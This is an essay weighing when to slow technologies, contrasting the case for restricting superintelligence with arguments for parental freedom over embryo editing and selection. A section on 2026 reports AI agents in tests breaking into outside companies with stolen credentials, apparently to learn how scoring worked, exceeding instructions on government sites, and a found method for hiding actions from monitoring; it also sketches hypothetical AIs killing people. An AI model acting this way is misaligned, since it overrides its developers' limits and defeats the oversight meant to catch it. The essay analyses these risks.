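2. *Who bears the harm.* Nielsen observes that markets make products safer when the danger falls quickly and visibly on the customer. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers soon learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear or is spread thinly over many people.

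3. *Reversibility.* People usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, which only works if they survive the errors. If they can undo the damage, they have less reason to slow the technology. One American military research programme, for example, looks for ways to reverse gene editing and to clean up after genetically modified organisms that escape.

4. *Speed compared with society's power to correct.* Lawmakers need time to notice a problem and agree on what to do about it. Sandberg mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people rarely understand a technology well while it is still easy to change. A fast-moving technology makes this worse.

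5. *The balance between attack and defence.* Some technologies help attackers more than defenders. Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse, and Bostrom notes that it also killed half of the vaccinated ones.

6. *Effects on other technologies.* Bostrom expected superintelligence to speed up the defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that it would make matters worse if it helped the attackers more.

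7. *The cost of delay.* Slowing a medical technology may mean that patients die who would have lived. Slowing a protective technology also leaves people exposed for longer to whatever it protects against.

8. *Enforceability.* Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large and visible facilities, few people want it and a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight. A leaky ban may still be worth having, as Nielsen argues.

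The criteria affect each other. Bostrom thought an imperfectly enforced rule might be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little damage, but that a single violation might be fatal with self-copying robots that could destroy the biosphere. The worse and less reversible the harm, the better the enforcement has to be, unless even a temporary delay would give people time to build a defence.

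Defenders of the proposal think that superintelligence does badly on nearly all of the first six criteria. The last two are harder for them to argue, because the potential benefits of superintelligence are also enormous and many companies and countries want it.

### Weighing catastrophe against delay

One simple way to combine the criteria is to slow a technology when doing so reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by more than the benefits lost to the delay. As a formula, a society should slow the technology when

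(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

where *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the slowdown, *p*₁ is the probability with it, *L* is the size of the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the cost of the delay.

Suppose that a ten-year delay would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 3%. Let one unit be the value of a year of the technology's ordinary benefits, so the delay forgoes 10 units, and suppose that the catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 units. The delay then avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 units, which is twice the benefits it forgoes, so the society should slow the technology.

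The table shows what happens when one estimate changes and the others stay as they were. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Probability of catastrophe | Loss if it happens | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Falls from 5% to 3% | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | Slow |
| The delay achieves less | Falls from 5% to 4.5% | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | Do not slow |
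| The worst harm is smaller | Falls from 5% to 3% | 100 | 2 | 10 | Do not slow |
| The technology would also end another risk | Falls from 5% to 3% | 1,000 | 20 | About 30 | Do not slow |

In the last case, the technology would end another danger that has a 0.2% chance each year of causing an equally bad catastrophe. Over a ten-year delay, that chance adds up to about 2%, so the delay creates as much risk as it removes, and people also lose ten years of the technology's ordinary benefits.

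In the second case, the answer changes because the delay reduces the risk by half a percentage point instead of two, and the break-even point is one. Nobody can measure the risk from a future technology nearly that precisely, so two careful people could easily reach opposite conclusions.

Under the rule, a high risk alone also doesn't justify a delay. If a technology had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and people would learn nothing useful while they waited, a ten-year pause would only postpone the danger. Advocates of a pause therefore have to explain what would happen during it to reduce the risk. The case for a permanent ban is different, because a ban that held would remove the risk entirely, along with all the benefits.

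How long a delay is justified depends on how bad extinction would be. If the loss includes all future generations, *L* might be millions of units or more, and a tiny reduction in risk would justify a long delay. Bostrom proposed as a rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster. On that view, the ordinary benefits lost to delay hardly matter, and the main drawback of waiting is that other existential risks continue in the meantime. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would give much more weight to the cures that arrive too late for them.

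### Whether anyone can tell which technologies are dangerous

Nielsen objects that the same technology can often be classed as either dangerous or protective. In the 1980s, for example, Ronald Reagan proposed a shield to protect the United States from long-range missiles, but many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely. If the shield blocked retaliation, the American government might be more willing to strike first, and the Soviet Union might act rashly out of fear that it would.

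Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a machine, raise a similar problem. Some people think they are obviously protective, because they might amplify human thinking and help people keep up with AI. Others think they are obviously dangerous, because companies or governments might use them to influence or dominate people. Nielsen says he has heard well-informed people take both views with equal confidence.

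Nielsen gives other examples. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may deter war, but it can also be used to devastate another country. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who keeps it from the victims. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom warns against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate, while others see geoengineering as a defence against climate change. Nielsen worries that a charity or government that funds "defensive" technology might unknowingly create worse problems than it solves.

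The best reply is that some technologies are easy to judge even if others are hard. Sandberg admits that predictions about technologies are often unreliable, but he thinks it fairly obvious that solar power is good on the whole and that a new long-lasting poison in the environment is bad. Nielsen himself agrees that fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk. But his examples already exist, and the framework is mainly supposed to help with technologies that don't yet, so the reply answers only part of his objection.

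It also helps to judge particular designs and uses instead of whole technologies. Nielsen says the effects of brain-computer interfaces will probably depend on who owns them, how secure they are and whether control is centralised. A government could allow an implant that helps a paralysed patient move a cursor and forbid one that lets the manufacturer alter what the patient wants, without deciding whether such interfaces are good or bad in general. The decision rule likewise requires only an estimate of what would happen if somebody slowed a particular activity, although that estimate may be difficult to make for a new technology.

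Nielsen would have several independent groups judge each technology regularly. He also points out that the approach assumes the problems technology causes should be solved with more technology, which gives still more power to the people who build it. People who distrust both AI companies and fertility companies may not be reassured by a plan that relies on fertility companies to protect us from AI.

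Sandberg lists human enhancement among the technologies whose overall value is unsettled or "deeply contested". He thinks it is especially hard to evaluate because people disagree about both what the result would be and what would count as a good one. He therefore does not show in his reply to Nielsen that enhancement is a protective technology. But that uncertainty isn't by itself a reason to slow enhancement. Under the decision rule, anyone who wants to slow it has to identify a harm that delay would reduce by enough to outweigh what families would lose by waiting.

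## The case for restricting AI in particular

When judging whether to slow a technology, Yudkowsky and Soares give the most weight to how large the worst harm could be and who would bear it. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they say the difference between AI and other technologies is "scope". They champion nuclear energy, human intelligence augmentation and even cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that doctors can one day revive them. They say they generally trust the human spirit to overcome obstacles, with superintelligence the one exception.

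### The scope argument

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish gambles by who could lose.

- **Oneself.** An inventor who tests a flying machine alone over an empty field risks only his own life, and may do so.
- **Informed customers.** Volunteers who understand the dangers may decide for themselves, even if the invention is "mad".
- **Bystanders.** Harm to people who never agreed to it can sometimes be worth accepting, if society as a whole gains enough.
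- **The whole species.** Nobody should gamble with everyone's life, least of all when the odds of winning are awful.

Yudkowsky and Soares give coal as an example of acceptable harm to bystanders, because they think the world was better off in the end. London burned a lot of coal and many people got lung cancer as a result, but industrialisation raised the standard of living across the board. The people who got cancer had not agreed to the risk, and some must have died before the gains reached them. So Yudkowsky and Soares do not think it is always wrong to endanger people without their consent.

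This makes it harder to explain why superintelligence is different, because its builders also promise an enormous general gain. The best answer is that people survived the harm from coal and could reduce it. After a smog killed thousands of Londoners in 1952, Parliament passed the Clean Air Act of 1956, and people today enjoy the wealth without most of the smoke. If a superintelligence killed everybody, nobody would be left to enjoy the gain or correct the mistake. But this only shows that the worst outcome would be far worse than it was with coal. Whether to build superintelligence also depends on how likely that outcome is, so the scope argument needs some reason to think the chance is more than negligible.

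### The four premises

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case for restricting AI with the claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone. They point out how easily a modern army would defeat one from the 1800s, and how completely humans dominate other animals. In one scenario, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancers, so that people have to turn to the AI for cures. They use the scenario to show that a much more intelligent opponent would have many ways to win, and don't predict that events would unfold this way.

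The journalist Kelsey Piper, reviewing the book in The Argument (*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*), thinks this is its strongest part, but prefers to compare a superintelligence to a parent. A 5-year-old who has got into the superglue doesn't realise that the glue on his hands gives him away. She thinks most human plans to contain a superintelligence would work about as well as a cookie raid by a kindergarten class.

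Their second premise is that nobody can yet align such a system. Companies train AI by rewarding behaviour they like, but they cannot predict from this what the system will pursue once it is much more capable. The book describes a hypothetical chatbot called Mink that a company has trained to keep users talking. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat all day. In a slightly more complicated version, it prefers to talk to artificial partners, so it kills the people. Even without hating anyone, an AI could kill people as a side effect, for instance by using up the oxygen or producing too much waste heat.

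The third premise is that engineers would get no second attempt after a failure. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a gap "between before and after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop engineers from changing its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Engineers can therefore test their methods only on weak systems, but the methods have to work on the first strong one.

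Lastly, no developer can solve the problem by stopping on its own, because its competitors would carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide ban, which governments would enforce by tracking every data centre, much as they enforce nuclear nonproliferation treaties. They expect the ban to last decades, and hope that humans with enhanced intelligence might use the time to solve alignment.

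Piper thinks the argument needs two more premises, which the book barely defends. The first is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own. If a company could build one that only answered questions honestly, people could use it to look for cancer treatments at much less risk. The second is that waiting for more warnings makes no sense. Piper herself offers a partial defense of the first premise. Companies want AI that can do an employee's whole job, so they may not build a harmless question-answering AI even if one is possible.

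### How an error in one embryo differs

An error in editing one embryo has none of these features. Suppose an editing tool changes the wrong gene and the child is born with a serious heart defect. That is terrible for the family, but doctors can treat the child, other clinics can abandon the method, and everyone else is as safe as before. The child will not resist attempts to correct the mistake. A clinic that waits for better evidence may lose business to a less careful rival, but the rival's errors will not harm the careful clinic's patients.

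Descendants may inherit a faulty genetic change, but it would not normally spread very far. Someone who carries the change on one of the two copies of a gene has a one-half chance of passing it to each child. If each carrier has two children, there will be one carrier on average in each generation. Carriers could also use embryo selection to avoid passing it on. The harm would be much larger if many clinics made the same faulty change before anyone noticed, for example because symptoms appeared only in middle age. Thousands of families might then suffer, but the change would not harm people who did not carry it.

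Embryo editing still puts most of the risk on the child and any descendants, who cannot consent, rather than on the parents who pay for it. Under the scope argument, the child is more like a bystander, such as a Londoner who breathed the coal smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares applaud harm to bystanders only in "certain cases". The scope argument therefore explains why an error in AI could be incomparably worse, but it does not show that parents should be free to edit embryos.

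### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI was responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

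Three other developers soon reported similar cases. On July 30, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta followed on August 5 and blamed a configuration error during testing by an outside firm. On September 18, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. It had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. KTVU notes that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

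OpenAI said on September 25 that its agents had also exceeded their instructions on American government websites during the summer. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys and used them to collect public data. In another case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

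These cases are strong evidence that the leading developers cannot reliably keep even today's agents within the limits they set. The largest attack is particularly worrying because the victim noticed it before the developer explained it.

The break-ins are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were taking tests that assigned them to hack, although the companies they broke into were not the intended targets. The break-ins had caused no significant harm by the end of November, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. People also found the agents, stopped them and repaired the flaws, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could do with a superintelligence.

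In September 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described swarms of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and get access to resources and the internet. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien see these incidents as steps towards the disaster they predicted. A more optimistic reader could reply that the incidents happened while the agents were still weak enough to stop, so engineers can learn from real failures. But these warnings only help if developers slow down enough to act on them.

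### The developers' own pauses

OpenAI was one of two developers that slowed down. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

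OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1. Later that month, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, said that in a review earlier in the year they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the evaluators had not verified this.

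No incident prompted Anthropic to delay its next model. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks so that it could protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors.

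The pauses show that competition does not prevent a developer from stopping briefly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although one day's price is weak evidence of how long investors would be patient. But Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. If alignment takes years to solve, no developer could wait that long and stay ahead.

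Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and partly because he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, though he has an obvious commercial interest in continuing. He still wants the law to require independent testing, and to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. So someone can oppose a worldwide ban and think AI will probably go well, but still want restrictions that hardly any other product faces.

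### How likely a catastrophe is

Yudkowsky puts the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on this scale above 95%. Among others who take the danger seriously, some put the risk that AI will turn against humanity at 25%, and some put it below 3%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

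At the other extreme, Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and former investment banker, told Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that the probability of AI doom by 2050 is "literally zero". He expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, but thinks that no single AI could take control of the future in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre.

Such figures are personal judgements. PauseAI, a campaign group, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often give no time limit. For example, Narayanan also sees a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one. He does not count that as doom, but many people would.

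But much of the disagreement is real. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

On alignment, Piper observes that some training works very reliably, since a chatbot asked for 2 + 2 will answer four every time. Nobody knows whether training a superintelligence to be harmless would work that reliably or would fail as it did with the chatbots that have threatened their users. Reading the book left her as uncertain as she was before.

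Whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity depends partly on what intelligence can do. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument requires only that each generation of models be more intelligent than the last, so that some later one will surpass humans. That seems right, but an AI could surpass humans without being able to defeat all of them. The need for experiments might slow a superintelligence down and give people time to notice.

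Asterisk's *More Was Possible* traces the core of the book's argument to online writing from 2005 to 2008, which predicted that an AI would improve itself extremely fast. Piper thinks the weakest part of the case is the idea that a laboratory might accidentally create superintelligence overnight. If progress is gradual, engineers can test alignment methods on systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones.

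Recent evidence suggests that AI progress is gradually speeding up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

The open questions greatly affect the probability that a superintelligence would cause human extinction. Suppose someone builds one. Let *a* be the probability that alignment fails, *b* the probability that no warning stops the system in time if it does, and *c* the probability that the system then kills everyone. The probability of extinction is *a* × *b* × *c*. If each is 50%, the result is 12.5%, and if each is 20%, it is 0.8%. To get 95%, each has to be about 98%. Near-certainty of extinction therefore requires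 great confidence at every step, which neither the book nor the incidents of 2026 seem to justify.

### Whether a much smaller probability is enough

Piper would still forbid companies to build superintelligence, although she suspects they will fail. If Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, she says, nobody would spend long wondering whether it was exaggerating its progress. She objects that a few companies are risking everybody's lives when they have no right to, and her objection doesn't require disaster to be close to certain.

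Yudkowsky compares AI to a plane with a 50-50 chance of crashing on take-off, which any sensible person would ground before running tests. The comparison holds even if the odds of a crash are much lower. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so a 1% chance of crashing would mean about 1,000 crashes daily, which nobody would accept. But grounding one plane does little harm when passengers can take another, whereas a worldwide halt to AI would delay whatever cures and wealth it could bring.

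The rule that weighs catastrophe against delay also works with lives. If a restriction reduces the probability of extinction by Δ*p*, it saves Δ*p* × 8 billion lives on average, counting only people alive today. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year, or 6 million. The longest delay that is worth its cost is then

Δ*p* × 8 billion ÷ 6 million per year

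If the restriction lowers the risk by one percentage point, it saves 80 million lives on average, and a delay of up to about 13 years is worthwhile. The limit falls to about 16 months if the reduction is a tenth of a point, and to about half a day if it is one in a million. The figure of 6 million deaths per year of delay is invented, and someone who counts future generations would accept far longer delays.

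A risk of a few per cent is enough to treat AI differently from embryo editing, provided that restriction would remove much of that risk. Botched edits would have to kill 80 million children to match the expected deaths from a 1% chance of human extinction. But a risk of a few per cent does not justify the same policy as a risk of 95%. It supports mandatory testing and pauses lasting months or years, perhaps with preparations for a ban, more clearly than it supports a decades-long halt.

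The argument fails if the probability is tiny. It would then resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite bliss outweighs anything they give up on earth. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many religions make the same promise, and that people reason badly about very small probabilities. Someone could likewise imagine a one-in-a-million chance that restricting AI would cause extinction by depriving people of a defence against some other danger, and the two risks would cancel out.

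Few people who have studied the question put the risk anywhere near as low as one in a million, though those who regard AI as a normal technology think such estimates should not guide policy. The same calculation can be applied to other technologies, so one that could spread a sufficiently dangerous pathogen might qualify as a second exception.

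## The case for leaving genetic choices to parents

Letting parents edit or select embryos as they like needs more justification than the fact that an error in one embryo cannot endanger the species. The arguments for allowing it come from moral philosophy, mostly from work unrelated to AI. Some are about who should decide, and others are about whether the results would be good.

### Nozick's genetic supermarket

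The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known proposal in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He noticed that biologists who worried about genetic engineering tended to ask what sort of person it should produce and who would control the process. He suggested a "genetic supermarket" that would fill the orders of individual parents "within certain moral limits". Nozick wrote that its great virtue is that it involves "no centralized decision fixing the future of human type(s)" (quoted in Gyngell and Douglas, *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*).

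Leaving genetic choices to parents limits the harm from bad choices, even if parents do not choose wisely. If a ministry picks the wrong trait, the mistake affects a whole generation, whereas parents who pick badly affect one child while other parents choose something else. This protection weakens if most parents want the same things.

A defender could make the stronger claim that parents have a right to choose their children's genes. Gyngell and Douglas look for a basis for an unlimited right and do not find one. Owning oneself might give a person rights over her own genes, but a child is a different person. Children are not property either, since parents may not sell or destroy them. The wide freedom parents have in raising children supports a limited right, since the state still requires schooling and steps in when parents neglect a child.

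### Agar's liberal eugenics

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, calls his position liberal eugenics, adopting a word that many defenders of enhancement avoid. Under the old eugenics, states sterilised people whom officials considered unfit, supposedly for the good of the population. Agar would instead let parents choose according to their own values, with the state taking no view about which people are best.

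Agar argues from the neutrality that liberal democracies already profess. Citizens disagree about what makes a good life, and the state is not supposed to settle the matter for them. If so, it may neither order parents to have more intelligent children nor forbid them from doing so. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberal Eugenics* points out, Agar's principles would also let parents deliberately have a less intelligent child, provided that lower intelligence is not a condition that calls for treatment. Someone who wants a more intelligent population would therefore have to hope that parents want the same.

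Agar would still limit parents' choices. He distinguishes a life plan, such as becoming a dancer, from the capacities useful in pursuing it. Parents cannot determine which life plan a child will adopt, so he thinks they should choose only traits that would help with any of them. For example, a height of 7 feet 2 inches would greatly help a basketball player but would be disastrous for a child who longs to be a jockey. Agar would forbid parents to make a child deaf, because that reduces the child's "real freedom". He would also forbid them to lighten a child's skin to spare the child from racism, because that leaves the racism in place.

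In *Liberalism and Eugenics*, Sparrow (2010) replies that somebody has to decide which traits are good in every life. If parents decide, existing prejudices will shape the next generation, which might turn out overwhelmingly white, blond and heterosexual. If the state decides, officials are once again judging which lives are better. The dilemma is real, but the state can limit how many of these judgements it makes. A law that forbids a short list of harmful choices requires far fewer judgements about the good life than British law, which forbids everything except a short list of permitted purposes.

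### The comparison with schooling

Parents already try to make their children more intelligent by reading to them, paying tutors and moving closer to better schools, and most people admire them for it. Agar concludes that if parents may produce a trait by changing a child's environment, they may also produce it by changing the child's genes. Archard, in *Genetic Enhancement and Procreative Autonomy*, calls this the "parity claim" and says it is one of the two foundations of liberal eugenics, along with the right of parents to make their own decisions about reproduction and upbringing.

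One objection is that a child can refuse to practise the violin but cannot refuse a gene. Agar answers that some upbringing is just as hard to escape, and that neither genes nor upbringing fixes how a person will live. That seems right, since nobody chooses a native language, for example, and it shapes a person's life at least as much as a few points of IQ.

But parents can stop lessons that are making a child miserable, whereas they cannot undo a genetic edit, and the child may pass it on. These differences concern the danger of the method, not whether it is wrong to want a more intelligent child. The parity claim is therefore a good argument against banning genetic enhancement of a trait that parents may pursue in other ways, but a poor one against making a clinic prove that its method is safe.

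### Procreative beneficence

The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu goes further than Agar. His principle of procreative beneficence, first published in 2001, holds that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one with the best chance of the best life. In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, he and Guy Kahane later described this as a "significant moral reason" that other considerations can outweigh. Under this principle, if two embryos differ only in that one would probably have mild asthma, the parents should implant the other.

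Some ordinary behaviour fits the principle. Bourne, Douglas and Savulescu (2012), in *Procreative beneficence and in vitro gametogenesis*, mention couples who delay having a baby until they have more money, so that the child will have a better life. Few people would call that sinister, although these couples are in effect choosing one child over another.

In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007), Sparrow objects that a reason to want the best is not a duty to produce it. Even the best parents don't do everything they think would be best for their children. It is also unclear what the best life is. If it is the most pleasant one, parents should pick the embryo with the most cheerful brain chemistry. If it is the one in which a person gets most of what she wants, they should perhaps pick a child with little ambition, because she will be easier to satisfy.

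Savulescu does not want the state to enforce procreative beneficence, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), he thinks the state might persuade parents with campaigns like those against smoking. Such a campaign would need an official view of which children are better, which Nozick and Agar wanted to avoid. The principle supports letting parents select, since it would be odd to forbid what they have good reason to do, but it fits less well with the idea that the state should be neutral about their choices.

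### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, ask whether people oppose enhancement because it would have bad results or just because it would be a change. They cite a survey that asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among the same six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with reliable service, about 60% wanted to keep it, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% wanted to keep it, and 5.8% preferred the reliable kind.

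Their test looks for the same bias in moral judgements, and works as follows.

1. Take a trait that comes in degrees, and someone who thinks that more of it would have bad results overall.
2. Ask whether less of it would have good results.
3. If the answer is no, the person believes that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.
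4. Ask why. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the world had happened to land on one.
5. If the person cannot give a good reason, suspect a bias in favour of the status quo.

Suppose that a safe and affordable treatment would make everybody slightly more intelligent. An opponent fears that people would get bored more easily, compete harder and invent worse weapons. If those fears are reason enough to reject the treatment, then making everybody slightly less intelligent should be an improvement, and a government could do that cheaply by allowing some lead into drinking water. Hardly anyone would accept this, so the opponent has to explain why the present level of intelligence is better than both a higher and a lower one.

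Evolution may already have found the best size for the heart relative to the body, but it is less likely to have found the best level of intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous, and these drawbacks mattered more when food was scarce and nobody could perform a caesarean. Evolution also favours traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not they make anyone's life better.

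Another explanation is the money and effort that change requires. The metric system may well be better than American units, but switching might still not be worth it. If children became more intelligent, schools would have to rewrite their lessons. Bostrom and Ord reply that people would make such adjustments once and keep the benefits permanently.

They also propose a double reversal test that takes these costs into account. Suppose that poison in the water lowers average IQ from 100 to 95 on today's scale, and that doctors use a permanent gene therapy to bring it back to 100. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so the average will rise to 105. Should the government add more poison to keep it at 100? If not, an average of 105 is apparently better than 100 even after everyone has paid the cost of adjusting. (The numbers are invented.)

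Some people may refuse to add the poison only because poisoning people is wrong, whatever they think of an average of 105. Bostrom and Ord accept that moral rules might distinguish the two cases. They claim only that the consequences are much the same.

The test is harder to apply to goods that depend on rank. If a university gives 1,000 places to the applicants with the highest scores, and every applicant gains ten points, the same 1,000 get in. Raising or lowering everyone's score makes no one better or worse off, so opponents don't have to explain why the current level is best, and whether the treatment is worthwhile depends on its cost. Height is largely like this. If everybody grew four inches taller, they would need new clothes and bigger cars and would gain almost nothing, so someone who opposes the change passes the test. Intelligence is partly like this too, but a researcher who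 finds a cure helps the sick even if all her colleagues have become equally clever.

The test has other limits. It gives a less definite answer about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. It assumes the treatment is medically safe, which nobody has shown for embryo editing. It shifts the burden of proof without settling the question, and Clarke (2016) argues that opponents can meet that burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked.

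The test also does not show that parents should decide, since a compulsory state programme that made everyone more intelligent could pass it just as easily. A defence of free enhancement therefore requires Nozick's or Agar's argument as well.

### Consent and the non-identity problem

A child's inability to consent to being edited cannot by itself make the choice wrong, because no child consents to an unedited genome or to a vaccination either. When a patient is too young to decide, doctors and parents normally ask what would be in the patient's interests. Ronald Green, another defender of parental choice, applies a similar standard to genes. He thinks parents may follow their own tastes only if most informed people would agree that the choice is reasonably good for the child.

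The complaint is much weaker against selection than against editing. Suppose a couple have two embryos, A and B, and implant B because of its higher predicted IQ. B grows up to suffer from severe depression. The parents have not made B worse off, because if they had chosen A, B would never have existed. B could complain only if life were so bad that it would have been better not to be born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

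Now suppose a clinic edits B, and the edit causes a heart defect. On the usual view, B would have existed anyway, with a healthy heart, and so has the same complaint as anyone a doctor has injured.

The defenders face this problem too. If selection cannot make B worse off, it cannot make B better off either, so parents who select cannot claim to do it for B's sake. Savulescu therefore bases procreative beneficence on making the world better rather than on what parents owe to a particular child. Agar's limits have the same problem. He criticised two Deaf women who sought a deaf sperm donor in the hope of having a deaf child, arguing that they had reduced the child's real freedom, but with another donor they would have had a different child.

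A state could still restrict selection that would leave future people badly off, even if no particular person could claim to have been harmed. Gyngell and Douglas borrow a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a community can choose a policy that makes life slightly better for a century but causes a catastrophe two centuries later. The choice also changes who is born, so none of the victims would have existed under the safer policy. Most people still think the community should choose the safer one.

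### Social pressure on parents

Parents who are legally free to refuse enhancement may still feel they have no choice. The philosopher Peter Singer fears a "height race", in which parents keep choosing taller children just to keep up. The table shows the payoff to one child, using invented numbers. Being taller than other children adds 3 points, being shorter subtracts 3, and the treatment subtracts 1.

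| | Other parents do not enhance | Other parents enhance |
|---|---|---|
| **These parents do not enhance** | 0 | −3 |
| **These parents enhance** | 2 | −1 |

A child is better off with the treatment whatever the other parents do. All the parents therefore choose it, and every child ends up with −1. A ban on choosing height would leave them all better off, at 0. This is the best argument for limiting which traits parents may choose, because it relies on what the parents themselves want for their children.

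Gyngell and Douglas think a race to have taller children might be fairly mild, because height seems to improve well-being directly only in men, and extreme height brings heart problems. They are more worried about immunity. One gene variant protects against malaria but makes people more susceptible to HIV. If every parent chose the version that guards against the more common disease, the other might spread through a whole population at once. They also fear that if all parents chose cheerful, outgoing children, groups would lose some of the variety of thinking that helps them solve difficult problems.

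Parents would feel pressure to enhance their children's intelligence, but the outcome need not be bad. If the treatment also brought each child 2 points that did not depend on rank, the lower right-hand cell would be 1 instead of −1, and everyone would gain from the race. Parents who disliked the idea would still feel pushed into it, as many already feel pushed into paying for private tutoring. Governments do not usually ban tutors in response, although they could reduce the pressure by limiting how much depends on a single exam.

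Since nobody knows which of these problems would arise, Gyngell and Douglas suggest that it may sometimes be best to allow a particular choice, monitor what parents do, and restrict it if problems appear. That would work better for height than for immunity, because the first sign of a problem with immunity might be an epidemic.

### The American constitutional argument

If parents had a constitutional right to edit embryos, an American court could strike down a ban. Paul Enríquez, who trained in biochemistry and law, argues for such a right in his 2021 book *Rewriting Nature*. He relies mainly on *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law for sterilising certain repeat offenders and recognised a right to have offspring. He says that right means little if the child is certain to suffer from disease and die young.

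His argument supports treating disease more clearly than it supports enhancement. He divides editing into four categories, and finds strong constitutional protection for editing that treats disease. He would prohibit changes to traits that raise concerns about unlawful discrimination, because he finds no constitutional protection for them. He thinks it is too early to regulate the other two categories, preventive uses and enhancement, because the traits involve many genes.

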